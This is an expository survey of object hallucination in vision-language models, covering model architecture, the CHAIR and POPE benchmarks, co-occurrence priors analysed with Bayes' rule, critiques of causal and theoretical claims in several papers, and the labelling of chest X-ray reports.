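# Object hallucination from co-occurrence priors in vision-language models, and the correction of generated medical reports

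## What vision-language models do and how false mentions of objects are measured

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and some text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text in reply. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and, in medicine, draft reports on X-rays. The models sometimes mention things that are not in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. The invented objects are often ones that usually accompany something in the picture, such as a fork beside a plate or a mouse beside a keyboard. One explanation is that the model has learned a co-occurrence prior, which makes it more likely to mention an object when another that usually appeared with it in the training data is present. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the problem this explains. Object hallucination matters most in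 medicine, where a false statement can harm a patient. One proposed safeguard there is to correct the report after the model has written it.

### From image to sentence

Many studies of hallucination test LLaVA, a model with a simple design that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), or its successors. Suppose a user gives LLaVA a photograph of a plate of broccoli and asks for a description. The vision encoder, a network called CLIP that was trained on pairs of images and captions, converts the picture into a grid of vectors Z, one for each patch of the image. A projection layer then multiplies these vectors by a matrix W. The resulting vectors, H = W · Z, have the same length as the word vectors in LLaVA's language model, an open chat model named Vicuna, which then processes image and text in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the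 same arrangement in a newer model, Qwen 2.5 VL, where the patch vectors enter the sequence like word embeddings.

At the end of the language model sits the language modelling head, a layer that turns the internal state into a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). The model picks a word, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

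p(answer | image, instruction) = p(word 1 | image, instruction) × p(word 2 | image, instruction, word 1) × …

Every factor depends on the image and the words already written. After "broccoli and a", the word "fork" may be probable because some patches look like a fork, or because forks often appear in sentences about plates of food. The head outputs a single number in either case. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives such an example, in which an older captioning system added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli. A model given only the preceding words also predicted "fork", while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

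Later systems keep the three-part design and enlarge it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a small network merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. The model also feeds features from three levels of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Medical systems use the same design. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers report generators that connect a visual encoder to a language model through an adapter and are trained mainly on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. MedGemma, described in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), has an image encoder tuned on medical images.

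### Three stages of training

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides the training of these models into three steps. In the first, developers pre-train the vision encoder and the language model separately, so the language model has already learned which things tend to go together before it receives any images.

The next stage is image-text alignment. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues trained only the projection matrix W on 595,000 image-caption pairs, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen. In the last stage, instruction tuning, the model learns to follow requests. Here they updated both W and the language model on 158,000 examples and kept the vision encoder frozen.

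Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write those examples without giving it any images. It worked from captions and object positions that people had attached to photographs in MSCOCO, a large public image collection with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. Li and colleagues suspect that instruction data of this sort contains plausible details that are not in the image, and that a model then learns to imitate them.

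Current training runs are far larger and have more stages. Qwen3-VL's training started with the connecting layer alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and continued with the whole model, including the vision encoder, on more than two trillion. It ended with fine-tuning on worked examples, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning.

### What counts as an object hallucination

An object hallucination is a statement that an object is in the image when it is not. Other errors concern objects that are in the image. *GLSim* (2025) gives the examples of calling a blue car red, which is an attribute error, and saying a cat is on the table when it is under it, which is a relation error. Reporting two cars when there is one is a count error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends this scheme to medical images, where reporting inflammation in a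 normal image is an object hallucination and reporting a 1 mm tumour as 3 mm is a size error.

Papers define hallucination differently. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also counts the omission of essential features as hallucination. It seems better to keep omissions separate, since a model can make fewer false mentions by mentioning less, and a definition that includes both would hide this tradeoff.

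### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

CHAIR and POPE are the two standard tests for object hallucination, and *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes them that way. Rohrbach and colleagues devised CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) for free-form captions. A program finds the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto the 80 MSCOCO categories, so that "player" becomes "person", and checks them against a list of objects in the image. That list combines the objects that annotators outlined with those mentioned in human-written captions. Either source alone has gaps. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of the scene.

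The metric has two forms:

- CHAIRi = mentions of absent objects ÷ all mentions of objects
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

One of the test photographs shows a woman on the phone. A captioning system described it as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent from the photograph, so the caption's CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. Another system wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and scored zero on both. Across both captions, one of five object mentions is false, so CHAIRi is 20%, and one of two captions contains a false mention, so CHAIRs is 50%.

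CHAIR's best-known weakness is that shorter captions tend to score better because they have fewer chances to include an error. Li and colleagues asked several models for captions using two nearly equivalent instructions, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second instruction, LLaVA's captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average, its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA had a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT under the first instruction but a higher one under the second.

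The same weakness can make a remedy look better than it is. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examined four versions of LLaVA-1.5 that developers had trained to prefer accurate answers over hallucinated ones. The version with the largest improvement cut CHAIRi from 14.4% to 3.4%, but the share of real objects it named also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%. Lee then made the original model stop earlier, by raising the score of the token that ends a caption, until it named as few real objects as each retrained version. For three of the four, early stopping alone reproduced between 58% and 86% of the improvement in CHAIRi. Those three still hallucinated somewhat less than the original model at equal coverage, so the training did reduce hallucination, but by much less than the raw scores imply.

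CHAIR also matches words without regard to context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It does not count an error when a caption describes two people and the image shows one, because the category "person" is on the list of objects in the image.

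### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to remove the influence of caption style. The model answers yes or no to questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

POPE draws the absent objects in three ways. For a photograph of a desk with a laptop, a keyboard and a cup, a question in the random setting might be about a giraffe. The popular setting uses the objects most frequent in the whole collection, perhaps a person. The adversarial setting uses the objects that most often appear with those in the picture, here probably a computer mouse. Li and colleagues chose the last two settings because their counts had linked hallucination to frequent and co-occurring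 objects.

The photographs and the questions about present objects are the same in all three settings, so a change in the number of wrong "yes" answers comes from the choice of absent objects. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports results for InternVL2.5-26B, an openly available model. Of the 1,500 questions about absent objects in each setting, the model wrongly answered "yes" to 60 in the random setting, 229 in the popular one and 361 in the adversarial one. Its hallucination rate, the share of these questions it answered "yes", was therefore 4%, 15% and 24%. The increase from the popular to the adversarial setting does not isolate the effect of co-occurrence, because objects that accompany many others also tend to be frequent overall.

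These counts also give precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the model reports. InternVL2.5-26B correctly answered "yes" for 1,402 of the 1,500 present objects, so its recall was 93.5% in every setting. Its precision was 1,402/(1,402 + 60), or 95.9%, with random objects and 1,402/(1,402 + 361), or 79.5%, with adversarial ones. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) computes precision for captions as 1 minus CHAIRi. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean.

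F1 can make a useless model look better than it is. A model that answers "yes" to every question has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The 2023 version of LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0%. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% however the question is worded. This weakens one argument for POPE, which is Li and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's F1 hardly changed across four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi varied a good deal across four caption prompts. Their check against captions is more convincing. MiniGPT-4, another early model, answered "no" when asked about 1,445 objects, and only five of these appeared in its own captions.

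POPE depends on the MSCOCO labels too. When Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the 500 images, 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, and they set aside many more as ambiguous. With corrected labels, most models' false positives nearly doubled in the random setting and fell slightly in the adversarial one. Many models also answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish good models well.

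### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but not reliably where people use the model. Zhou and colleagues give the example of grass and sky, which appear together so often in training images that a model may add a sky when describing a picture that has only grass. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation instead of on the thing to be recognised. For example, a model may report a mouse whenever it detects a keyboard, and on ordinary photographs it will usually be right. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a model relies on shortcuts. Detecting them requires tests on images where the correlation fails, such as keyboards without a mouse or, in the best-known medical case, collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

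### Chest X-ray reports and their labels

A radiologist's report on a chest X-ray is a short free text, with a section called the Impression that sums up the key findings. A finding is an observation such as fluid around the lung, and much of the text records findings that the radiologist looked for and did not see. To make such texts countable, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, settled on 14 labels, which they chose for their frequency in reports and their clinical relevance. A program marks each one as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention it. ("No Finding" can only be positive or blank.)

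The table shows the labels that Irvin and colleagues' program assigned to one report. The report's author noted a normal outline of the heart and central chest, a diffuse pattern in the lungs that might be an infection or old scarring, no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax, and old rib fractures. The last column gives the accuracy of a later program, CheXbert, as an F1 score.

| Label | Meaning | Sample report | CheXbert F1 |
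|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | no abnormality reported | blank | 0.640 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | widened outline of the heart and central chest | negative | 0.713 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | blank | 0.815 |
| Lung Lesion | nodule, mass or similar spot | blank | 0.664 |
| Lung Opacity | abnormally white area in the lung | positive | 0.741 |
| Edema | excess fluid in the lung tissue | blank | 0.881 |
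| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid or other material | negative | 0.877 |
| Pneumonia | lung infection | uncertain | 0.835 |
| Atelectasis | lung tissue that has not fully expanded | blank | 0.940 |
| Pneumothorax | air between lung and chest wall (collapsed lung) | negative | 0.928 |
| Pleural Effusion | fluid between lung and chest wall | negative | 0.919 |
| Pleural Other | other change in the lining of the lung | blank | 0.534 |
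| Fracture | broken bone | positive | 0.791 |
| Support Devices | tubes, lines, drains, pacemakers | blank | 0.888 |

Irvin and colleagues' program searches a report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then applies rules to detect uncertainty and negation. The order of the rules matters because a simple rule about "exclude" would label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative if it ran before the rule that marks the phrase as uncertain. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with BERT, a language model that converts the whole report into one vector, and 14 small output layers that each choose a class for one label. They trained it first on the rule-based program's output for about 190,000 reports and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand. On 687 reports from another hospital's collection, it reached an average F1 of 0.798,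 compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a radiologist whose labels they scored against a colleague's. As the table shows, CheXbert is dependable for pneumothorax and effusion but poor for several rarer or vaguer labels.

Researchers can score a generated report by running the labeller on it and on the radiologist's report of the same image, then comparing the labels. Suppose that a model, given the X-ray in the table, reports the lung opacity, adds a pleural effusion and leaves out the fractures. One of its two positive labels is correct, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the radiologist's two findings, so recall is also 1/2. The effusion is a false finding, and the missing fractures are an omission. The labels do not record which side an effusion is on, so this method misses an effusion reported on the wrong side. It also counts a real abnormality as a false finding if the model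 reports it but the radiologist did not.

A holiday photo caption that mentions a nonexistent bench does little harm, because most readers can see the photo. Blind readers are an exception, and Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which many of them preferred a correct caption to a complete one. The doctor who orders a chest X-ray often acts on the written report, and checking it against the image takes training. A falsely reported pneumothorax can lead to an unnecessary drain, and a falsely reported pneumonia to unnecessary antibiotics. A captioning model can avoid false mentions by saying less, but this isn't safe in a medical report. If the report doesn't mention the pleura, a doctor may assume it is normal, and a missed pneumothorax can be more dangerous than an invented one.

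## Theory: how a co-occurrence prior becomes a false report

When a model answers a question about an object, it can draw on how the relevant part of the picture looks and on what the rest of the scene makes likely. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. Let o stand for the presence of the object, s for the rest of the scene and e for the visual evidence about the object itself. Then

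P(o | s, e) / P(not o | s, e) = [P(o | s) / P(not o | s)] × [P(e | o, s) / P(e | not o, s)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which reflect how often such scenes contain the object. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the visual evidence fits the object being present than absent. A co-occurrence prior acts through the prior odds.

### A keyboard that is not there

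Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a monitor, and four in five such desks have a keyboard, so the prior odds of a keyboard are 4 to 1. The area in front of the monitor is dim, and what is visible there is three times as likely if there is no keyboard as if there is one. The odds after seeing the picture are 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, a probability of 57%, so a model that picks the more probable answer will answer "yes" when asked whether there is a keyboard. With an even prior, the odds would be 1/3 and the probability 25%, and the model would answer "no".

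The effect of the prior depends on how clear the picture is:

| Visual evidence against a keyboard | Probability with a 4 to 1 prior | Probability with an even prior |
|---|---|---|
| none either way | 80% | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 4 to 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 to 1 | 29% | 9% |
| 100 to 1 | 4% | 1% |

If the area is completely dark, the prior decides the answer alone. In a sharp picture it makes almost no difference.

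*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of this equation to explain why models hallucinate after instruction tuning. Captions and instruction data describe scenes in stereotyped ways, so training can push the prior odds for some objects so high that they outweigh weak or contrary visual evidence. Its prior, however, depends only on the text. A monitor that is visible but not mentioned would therefore count as visual evidence for a keyboard rather than as part of the prior, even though the paper's experiments study such scenes. It is better to split the image into scene and local evidence, as above. *HalLoc* (2025) also separates the sources of a false answer, by whether that answer is more probable than the correct one given the question alone, the image alone or both.

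The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it does not show that a model computes a prior and a likelihood ratio separately. A probability of 57% could also come from an even prior and evidence that favours a keyboard by 4 to 3, for example if a dark book on the desk looks like one. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the other fixed.

### Why training rewards the prior

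Training adjusts a model to make the words in the training data more probable. The best possible output under this objective is each word's true probability, including whatever the scene contributes to it. *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) makes the similar point that training may reward models that read three-dimensional scans for basing their answers on associations between objects instead of on the scan.

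Suppose that 80 of 100 desks with monitors also have a keyboard, and that the visual evidence always favours one answer by 3 to 1 and is right for three desks in four. A model with an even prior follows the evidence, so it misses 20 keyboards and reports 5 that are not there, a total of 25 errors. A model with a 4 to 1 prior always reports a keyboard, because even contrary evidence leaves the probability of one at 57%. It makes 20 errors, all false reports. Training therefore favours the second model, although it hallucinates four times as often.

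In a furniture showroom where 40 of 100 such desks have a keyboard, the model with the 4 to 1 prior would make 60 errors, while the other model would still make 25. Using the prior is rational on data like the training data, and it raises the average error only where the association does not hold.

This reasoning assumes that a false report and a missed object are equally bad. If false reports are worse, the model can keep the prior but use a higher probability threshold for reporting an object. With a threshold of 80%, the model with the 4 to 1 prior reports a keyboard only when the visual evidence favours there being one, and it makes the same 5 false reports and 20 omissions as the model with the even prior.

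A prior can also be stronger than the data justify. If fine-tuning raised the model's prior odds from 4:1 to 20:1, the same dim picture would give a probability of 87%. That would be too high even for ordinary desks, and weakening the prior would make the model more accurate overall.

Researchers disagree about which prior a model should have. *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (2025) treats a uniform prior as ideal for visual tasks and divides out the language model's prior. *NoLan* (2026) also proposes suppressing the prior, but concedes that such priors generally help a model understand context. A uniform prior suits a test like POPE, where half the questions are about absent objects, better than it suits ordinary photographs, so a method could score well on POPE by discarding knowledge that is useful elsewhere.

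Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, keep the prior in a program that detects false mentions in captions. They train one classifier on data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position in the caption and for each number of repetitions. Its output f, the probability that the object is real, then gives the likelihood ratio f/(1 − f). A separate model, trained on the natural proportions, estimates a prior g from position and repetition alone. The combined probability is

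f × g / [f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g)]

With f = 0.25 and g = 0.8, this gives 57%, the same as for the keyboard. The same method could handle companions instead of position and repetition, as long as the proportions in the training data match those where people use the detector.

A low average hallucination rate can hide a strong prior. *SpurLens* (2025) writes the overall rate as (1 − β) × (rate without the companion) + β × (rate with it), where β is the share of images lacking the object that do contain its companion. If β is 1%, and a model hallucinates in half of those images and never elsewhere, its overall rate is only 0.5%. *SpurLens* then estimates the rate with the companion by dividing the overall rate by β, assuming that the rate without it is about zero. A small error in that assumption can greatly distort the estimate. If the model also hallucinated in 0.5% of the other images,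 the estimate would be nearly 100%, twice the true value.

### Objects the caption has already named

A model can also hallucinate an object because the caption has already named another object that often appears with it. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, looked for this effect in captions of 2,000 MSCOCO photographs. For 20% of the objects that LLaVA hallucinated and 16% of those that mPLUG-Owl hallucinated, the object was the one that appeared most often in the training data with something the caption had already named. However, the paper gives no such figure for real objects, and the earlier object was presumably often visible, so its presence in the image could have prompted the hallucination instead of its name in the caption.

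In principle, a model's own words add no information about a picture it has already taken into account. But the captions in its training data came mostly from people who could see the scene, so the word "mouse" was real evidence that a keyboard was nearby. When the model writes its own caption, the word still raises the probability it assigns to a keyboard, even if the mouse was a guess. Suppose a false "mouse" raises the prior odds of a keyboard from 4:1 to 12:1. With the same dim picture, the probability of a keyboard rises from 57% to 80%. Treating a guess as evidence in this way is an error even on ordinary photographs, where relying on the scene is not.

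Hallucinations become more frequent as captions go on. Zhou and colleagues found them concentrated towards the end and suggested that earlier errors accumulate. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divides 1,500 captions by LLaVA-1.5 into separate claims. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 4.1% in the first claim to 6.8% in the second, 9.7% in the third and 17.9% from the fourth onwards. This pattern alone is weak evidence that earlier words lead to later hallucinations, since captions usually begin with the most obvious things and mention small or doubtful ones afterwards.

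Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. Hallucinations came earlier in the response when they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details, and also when they cropped the image to about a third of its area. They conclude that length itself is not the cause. In their account, producing a complete description without repetition leads a model to guess once it runs out of objects it can recognise. The added sentences could also have raised the probability of objects that often appear with those they named, but cropping adds no words, so that result fits Zheng and colleagues' account better. The two accounts are compatible, because a model that is guessing may well name an object that often appears with those already mentioned.

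The models also received five different prompts for each image. On average, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five responses. Most recurred under different wordings, so the image probably influences which objects the models hallucinate.

How often a model reports a missing object also depends on how it is asked. Yang and colleagues edited objects out of photographs and found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the missing object in 47% of its descriptions, but answered "yes" only 3.6% of the time when asked directly whether the object was there. They chose images on which several models hallucinated in descriptions, which exaggerates the gap.

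A word that comes from the text rather than the image can still be correct. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) sorts the words of LLaVA-1.5's captions by how much the image affected them. Most of the hallucinated objects and most of the real ones were among the words that the image hardly affected.

### The causal graph of Causal-HalBench

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with a structural causal model, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. The variables are the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence bias C, and the arrows are X → Y, Q → Y, C → X and C → Y. C is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y. It opens the backdoor path X ← C → Y, through which the image and answer can be related even if the model has not recognised the object.

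To cut this path, Xu and colleagues intervene on the image. They replace one object with another that seldom accompanies the rest of the scene, and write do(X = x′) for the act of setting the image to the edited version x′. They define two quantities:

- average causal effect = E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]
- direct causal strength = E[Y | do(X = x′), Q]

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each expectation E is an accuracy. An edit might replace a monitor with a toaster. If the model then misses a keyboard that is still on the desk, or stops reporting a mouse that was never there, the monitor had been influencing its answers. The average causal effect captures both changes. The direct causal strength is the accuracy on questions about the toaster. Xu and colleagues call the error rate on these questions a hallucination rate, although a model that overlooks the toaster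 has omitted an object rather than hallucinated one.

C is probably not a confounder. Zohrabi and colleagues describe a real one, an object's position in the caption. The model's attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, and hallucinated objects tend to come late, which creates a misleading relation between attention and error. Averaged over whole captions, real objects receive more attention than hallucinated ones, but at most individual positions hallucinated objects receive as much or more.

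Xu and colleagues define C partly as a pattern in the training data and partly as the model's tendency to link objects. That tendency is stored in the model's weights, and changing the weights does not alter a photograph, so there is no arrow from it to the image X. A trained model's weights do not vary, so they cannot create a correlation, even though people's habit of putting keyboards next to monitors shapes both the photographs and, through training, the weights. With the weights fixed, the answer Y depends only on the image, the question Q and any randomness in choosing words. The model would respond the same way to an edited image and an identical natural one, so P(Y | do(X = x), Q) = P(Y | X = x, Q), and there is no backdoor path to block.

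The experiment is still useful. A better graph would split the image into the object and its companion, each with its own arrow to the answer. The companion's arrow represents the co-occurrence prior, which is a direct effect of the image on the answer. Editing the companion measures this effect. Natural photographs are less suitable because companions appear along with other things, such as clutter, that may make objects harder to see.

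However, the edit must leave everything else intact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their image generator may disturb neighbouring objects or blend the new one in badly, and they removed poor images by hand. Direct causal strength also lacks a comparison with toasters in kitchens, so it cannot distinguish a model that misses the toaster on the desk because it is unexpected there from one that is bad at recognising toasters.

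### Two theorems and what they assume

Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that less co-occurrence in training leads to fewer errors. They assume two objects, each present half the time, with normally distributed features and a linear score for each. They add the first object's score to the second's to represent the influence of an earlier word. A fraction ρ of the training samples contains both objects.

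The proof fails at its last step. If a is the combined strength of the two objects' signals, d the number of features and N the number of samples, the paper's formula for the error rate simplifies to Φ(−a / √(a + 2d/(Nρ))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This error rate falls as ρ increases, but Zhou and colleagues state that it rises. With a = 1 and d/N = 1, it is 37% at ρ = 0.25 and 33% at ρ = 0.5. The formula also covers only cases where both objects are present or both are absent, so it omits the case that matters for hallucination, where one is present and the other is absent. These problems do not affect their empirical findings, but the theorem does not support those findings.

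In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) analyse confidence in a setting without images. Each input is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. In one region the position predicts the label 99% of the time, much as a surname may predict a birthplace, and elsewhere the label is random. They study kernel interpolation, which fits every training example exactly and predicts new cases from their similarity to old ones. They prove that if such a method also generalises well, then with enough data its output in the predictable region approaches +0.98 or −0.98, even for unseen inputs. A filter that flags only low-confidence answers will therefore miss the errors in that region.

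The theorem requires either a particular relation between the number of examples and the number of dimensions or a specially built kernel. It applies to neural networks only to the extent that they behave like kernel methods, and networks used in practice may not. It also supports using the prior, because the confident answers in that region are right 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to practice. They trained small language models on profiles of invented people and controlled how reliably a person's surname predicted a personal attribute. As the link grew stronger, methods for detecting hallucinations and training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people both became less effective. Models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

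### Predictions

The main rival to a co-occurrence prior is visual confusion, where a model reports a keyboard because something in the picture looks like one. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Co-occurrence prior | Visual confusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about absent objects that are equally common overall | more false "yes" answers for companions of visible objects | more for objects that look like something in the image |
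| Remove the monitor from a desk without a keyboard | fewer reports of a keyboard | little change |
| Blur the area where a keyboard would be | more reports of a keyboard if a monitor is visible | errors that depend on what the blurred area resembles |
| Name a monitor in the prompt and keep the image | more reports of a keyboard | little change |
| Weaken the prior | fewer false reports, but more missed objects where the view is poor | little change in either |

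One way to carry out the last test is contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of words that the model would also favour without a clear image. If this reduces false reports without causing more omissions, the prior was probably stronger than the data justified.

A model's confidence in a hallucinated object is harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that models were mostly uncertain about the objects they hallucinated, while Wang and colleagues describe confident errors. Both findings are consistent with the odds equation. A moderate prior and mild contrary evidence give the object a probability of 57%, whereas a prior of 20 to 1 and a completely dark picture give it 95%. Filters based on confidence should therefore catch hallucinations more easily when visible evidence counts against the object than when the image contains no evidence either way.

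## Counts of hallucinated objects against training statistics

If a co-occurrence prior causes many hallucinations, the objects a model invents should often be ones that its training data pair with something in the picture. Researchers can test this by comparing counts of the invented objects with counts from the training data, without editing an image or examining the model's components.

### Captioning systems in 2018

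Rohrbach and colleagues made an early count of this kind when they introduced CHAIR. Their captioning systems were much smaller than today's models and were trained on MSCOCO captions. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects, and all but one of the systems hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object. A false "dining table" often followed the words "sitting" or "top", a false "sink" followed "kitchen", and a false "bed" followed "laying". The systems also tended to add a laptop to captions for pictures of cats and a chair to captions for pictures of dogs.

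Rohrbach and colleagues compared these errors with the predictions of an image-only model and a language-only model, as in the broccoli example, to find out whether the errors came from language or vision. The language-only model's score for a hallucinated word was 1/R, where R is the word's rank among the model's predictions. A false "fork" would score 1 if the model ranked it first and 0.1 if the model ranked it tenth. They then removed parts of a captioning system called TopDown step by step, which raised its CHAIRi from 7.5% to as much as 18.2%. The versions that hallucinated most made errors that the language-only model also predicted, while the errors of the better versions agreed more with the image-only model.

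We would expect this from Bayes' rule, since a prior matters more when the visual evidence is poor. But a model trained on captions learns stock phrases as well as which objects appear together. For example, after "sitting on top of a", the word "table" is likely no matter what else is in the picture.

Rohrbach and colleagues also trained systems on a split of MSCOCO in which no pair of objects from the test captions occurs in the training captions. A system that relies on familiar pairs should do worse on this split. The share of TopDown's captions with a hallucination rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and two other systems also got worse. A fourth improved, but its object detector had been trained on the test images. TopDown's rate was higher still, at 12.1%, when the test images included kinds of object that were missing from its training data. Unfamiliar images may therefore increase hallucination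 in general, so the new pairings may not explain the rise to 11.3%.

### Hit ratios for frequent objects and companions

Li and colleagues extended the counts to models built on large language models. They suspected that the instruction data contributed to hallucination, because older models without instruction tuning hallucinated less. OSCAR, one of these older models, mentioned an absent object in 13.0% of its captions, compared with 32.7% of LLaVA's short captions. Developers had built most of the instruction data from MSCOCO images, so Li and colleagues used MSCOCO's object counts to estimate how often objects appeared in it.

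They ranked the 80 categories by how often they appear in MSCOCO, and again by how often they appear with a given object, such as a dining table. Their measure is the hit ratio:

HR@k = average over images of (hallucinated objects in the top k ÷ all hallucinated objects)

Suppose one caption falsely mentions a chair and a toaster, and another falsely mentions a person. If chairs and people are in the top ten and toasters are not, the captions have ratios of 1/2 and 1, and HR@10 is their average, 75%. A caption with no hallucinations has no ratio, so the average excludes it. The table gives the results for the top ten, in percent.

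| Model | Most frequent objects | Companions of a dining table | Companions of a chair | Companions of a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 55 | 66 | 59 | 76 |
| LLaVA | 46 | 56 | 52 | 69 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 42 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46 | 56 | 57 | 64 |

If models hallucinated all 80 categories equally often, any ten would account for 12.5% of the errors. The ten most frequent categories actually account for three to six times that share. Below the top ten, hallucinations track frequency much less closely. In LLaVA's captions, the top ten categories account for 48% of all hallucinations, those ranked 31st to 40th for 3%, and those ranked 41st to 50th for 9%. Two of the other three models also hallucinate the categories ranked 41st to 50th more often than those ranked 31st to 40th.

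The ratios for companions are higher than those for frequent objects in every row, but this doesn't show that co-occurrence has an effect beyond frequency. The companion columns cover only images that contain a dining table, a chair or a car, whereas the first column covers all images. A fair comparison would require the share of hallucinations in images with a dining table that belongs to the ten most frequent objects overall, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

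### The CoScore of a caption

Zhou and colleagues measured co-occurrence in a way that partly allows for frequency. If S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention object a, the association between two objects is

|S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|)

Suppose that 400 descriptions mention a keyboard, 300 mention a mouse and 210 mention both. The association between keyboard and mouse is 210/(400 + 300), or 0.3. If 9,600 descriptions mention a person and 200 of these also mention a keyboard, the association between person and keyboard is 200/(9,600 + 400), or 0.02. Half of the descriptions that mention a keyboard also mention a person, but people are so common that this is weak evidence of a link between the two.

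A caption's CoScore adds up these associations:

CoScore = Σᵢ Σⱼ |S(oᵢ) ∩ S(oⱼ)| / (|S(oᵢ)| + |S(oⱼ)|)

Here i runs over the hallucinated objects and j over all the other objects in the caption. Zhou and colleagues had MiniGPT-4 describe 5,000 MSCOCO training images. Captions with hallucinations tended to have higher CoScores than those without, but the paper only plots the two distributions and gives no number for the difference.

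The formula is also flawed because it sums only over hallucinated objects. A caption without any scores zero by definition, so comparing the scores of captions with and without hallucinations would be uninformative. Zhou and colleagues probably calculated something else, because they report that for six models, 11% to 30% of the captions with above-average scores contained hallucinations. Under the printed formula, this would have to be 100%. If they summed over all the objects in a caption, long captions would score higher because they contain more pairs (four objects form 12 ordered pairs, and eight form 56). Long captions also have more chances to include an error, so the two groups could differ even if co-occurrence played no part. Averaging over pairs and comparing hallucinated with real objects in the same caption would avoid both problems.

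### Counts since 2024

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, used co-occurrence counts to choose test images. They worked with GQA, a collection of photographs with detailed labels, and calculated how likely each companion is given an object:

P(companion | object) = frequency of the two together ÷ frequency of the object

They then picked images that contain the object and something that rarely appears with it, but none of the objects that usually do. The table compares 50 such images with 50 random ones by the percentage of mentioned objects that were actually in the image.

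| Model | Random images | Images without the usual companions |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4V | 64.1 | 61.6 |

All three models did worse on the chosen images, as we would expect if they relied on co-occurrence priors. With so few images, the declines for InstructBLIP and GPT-4V could be due to chance. The chosen images also contained 1.69 more objects on average, which may have made them harder to describe. A more direct test would count how many of the hallucinated objects were absent objects that usually appear alongside those in the image.

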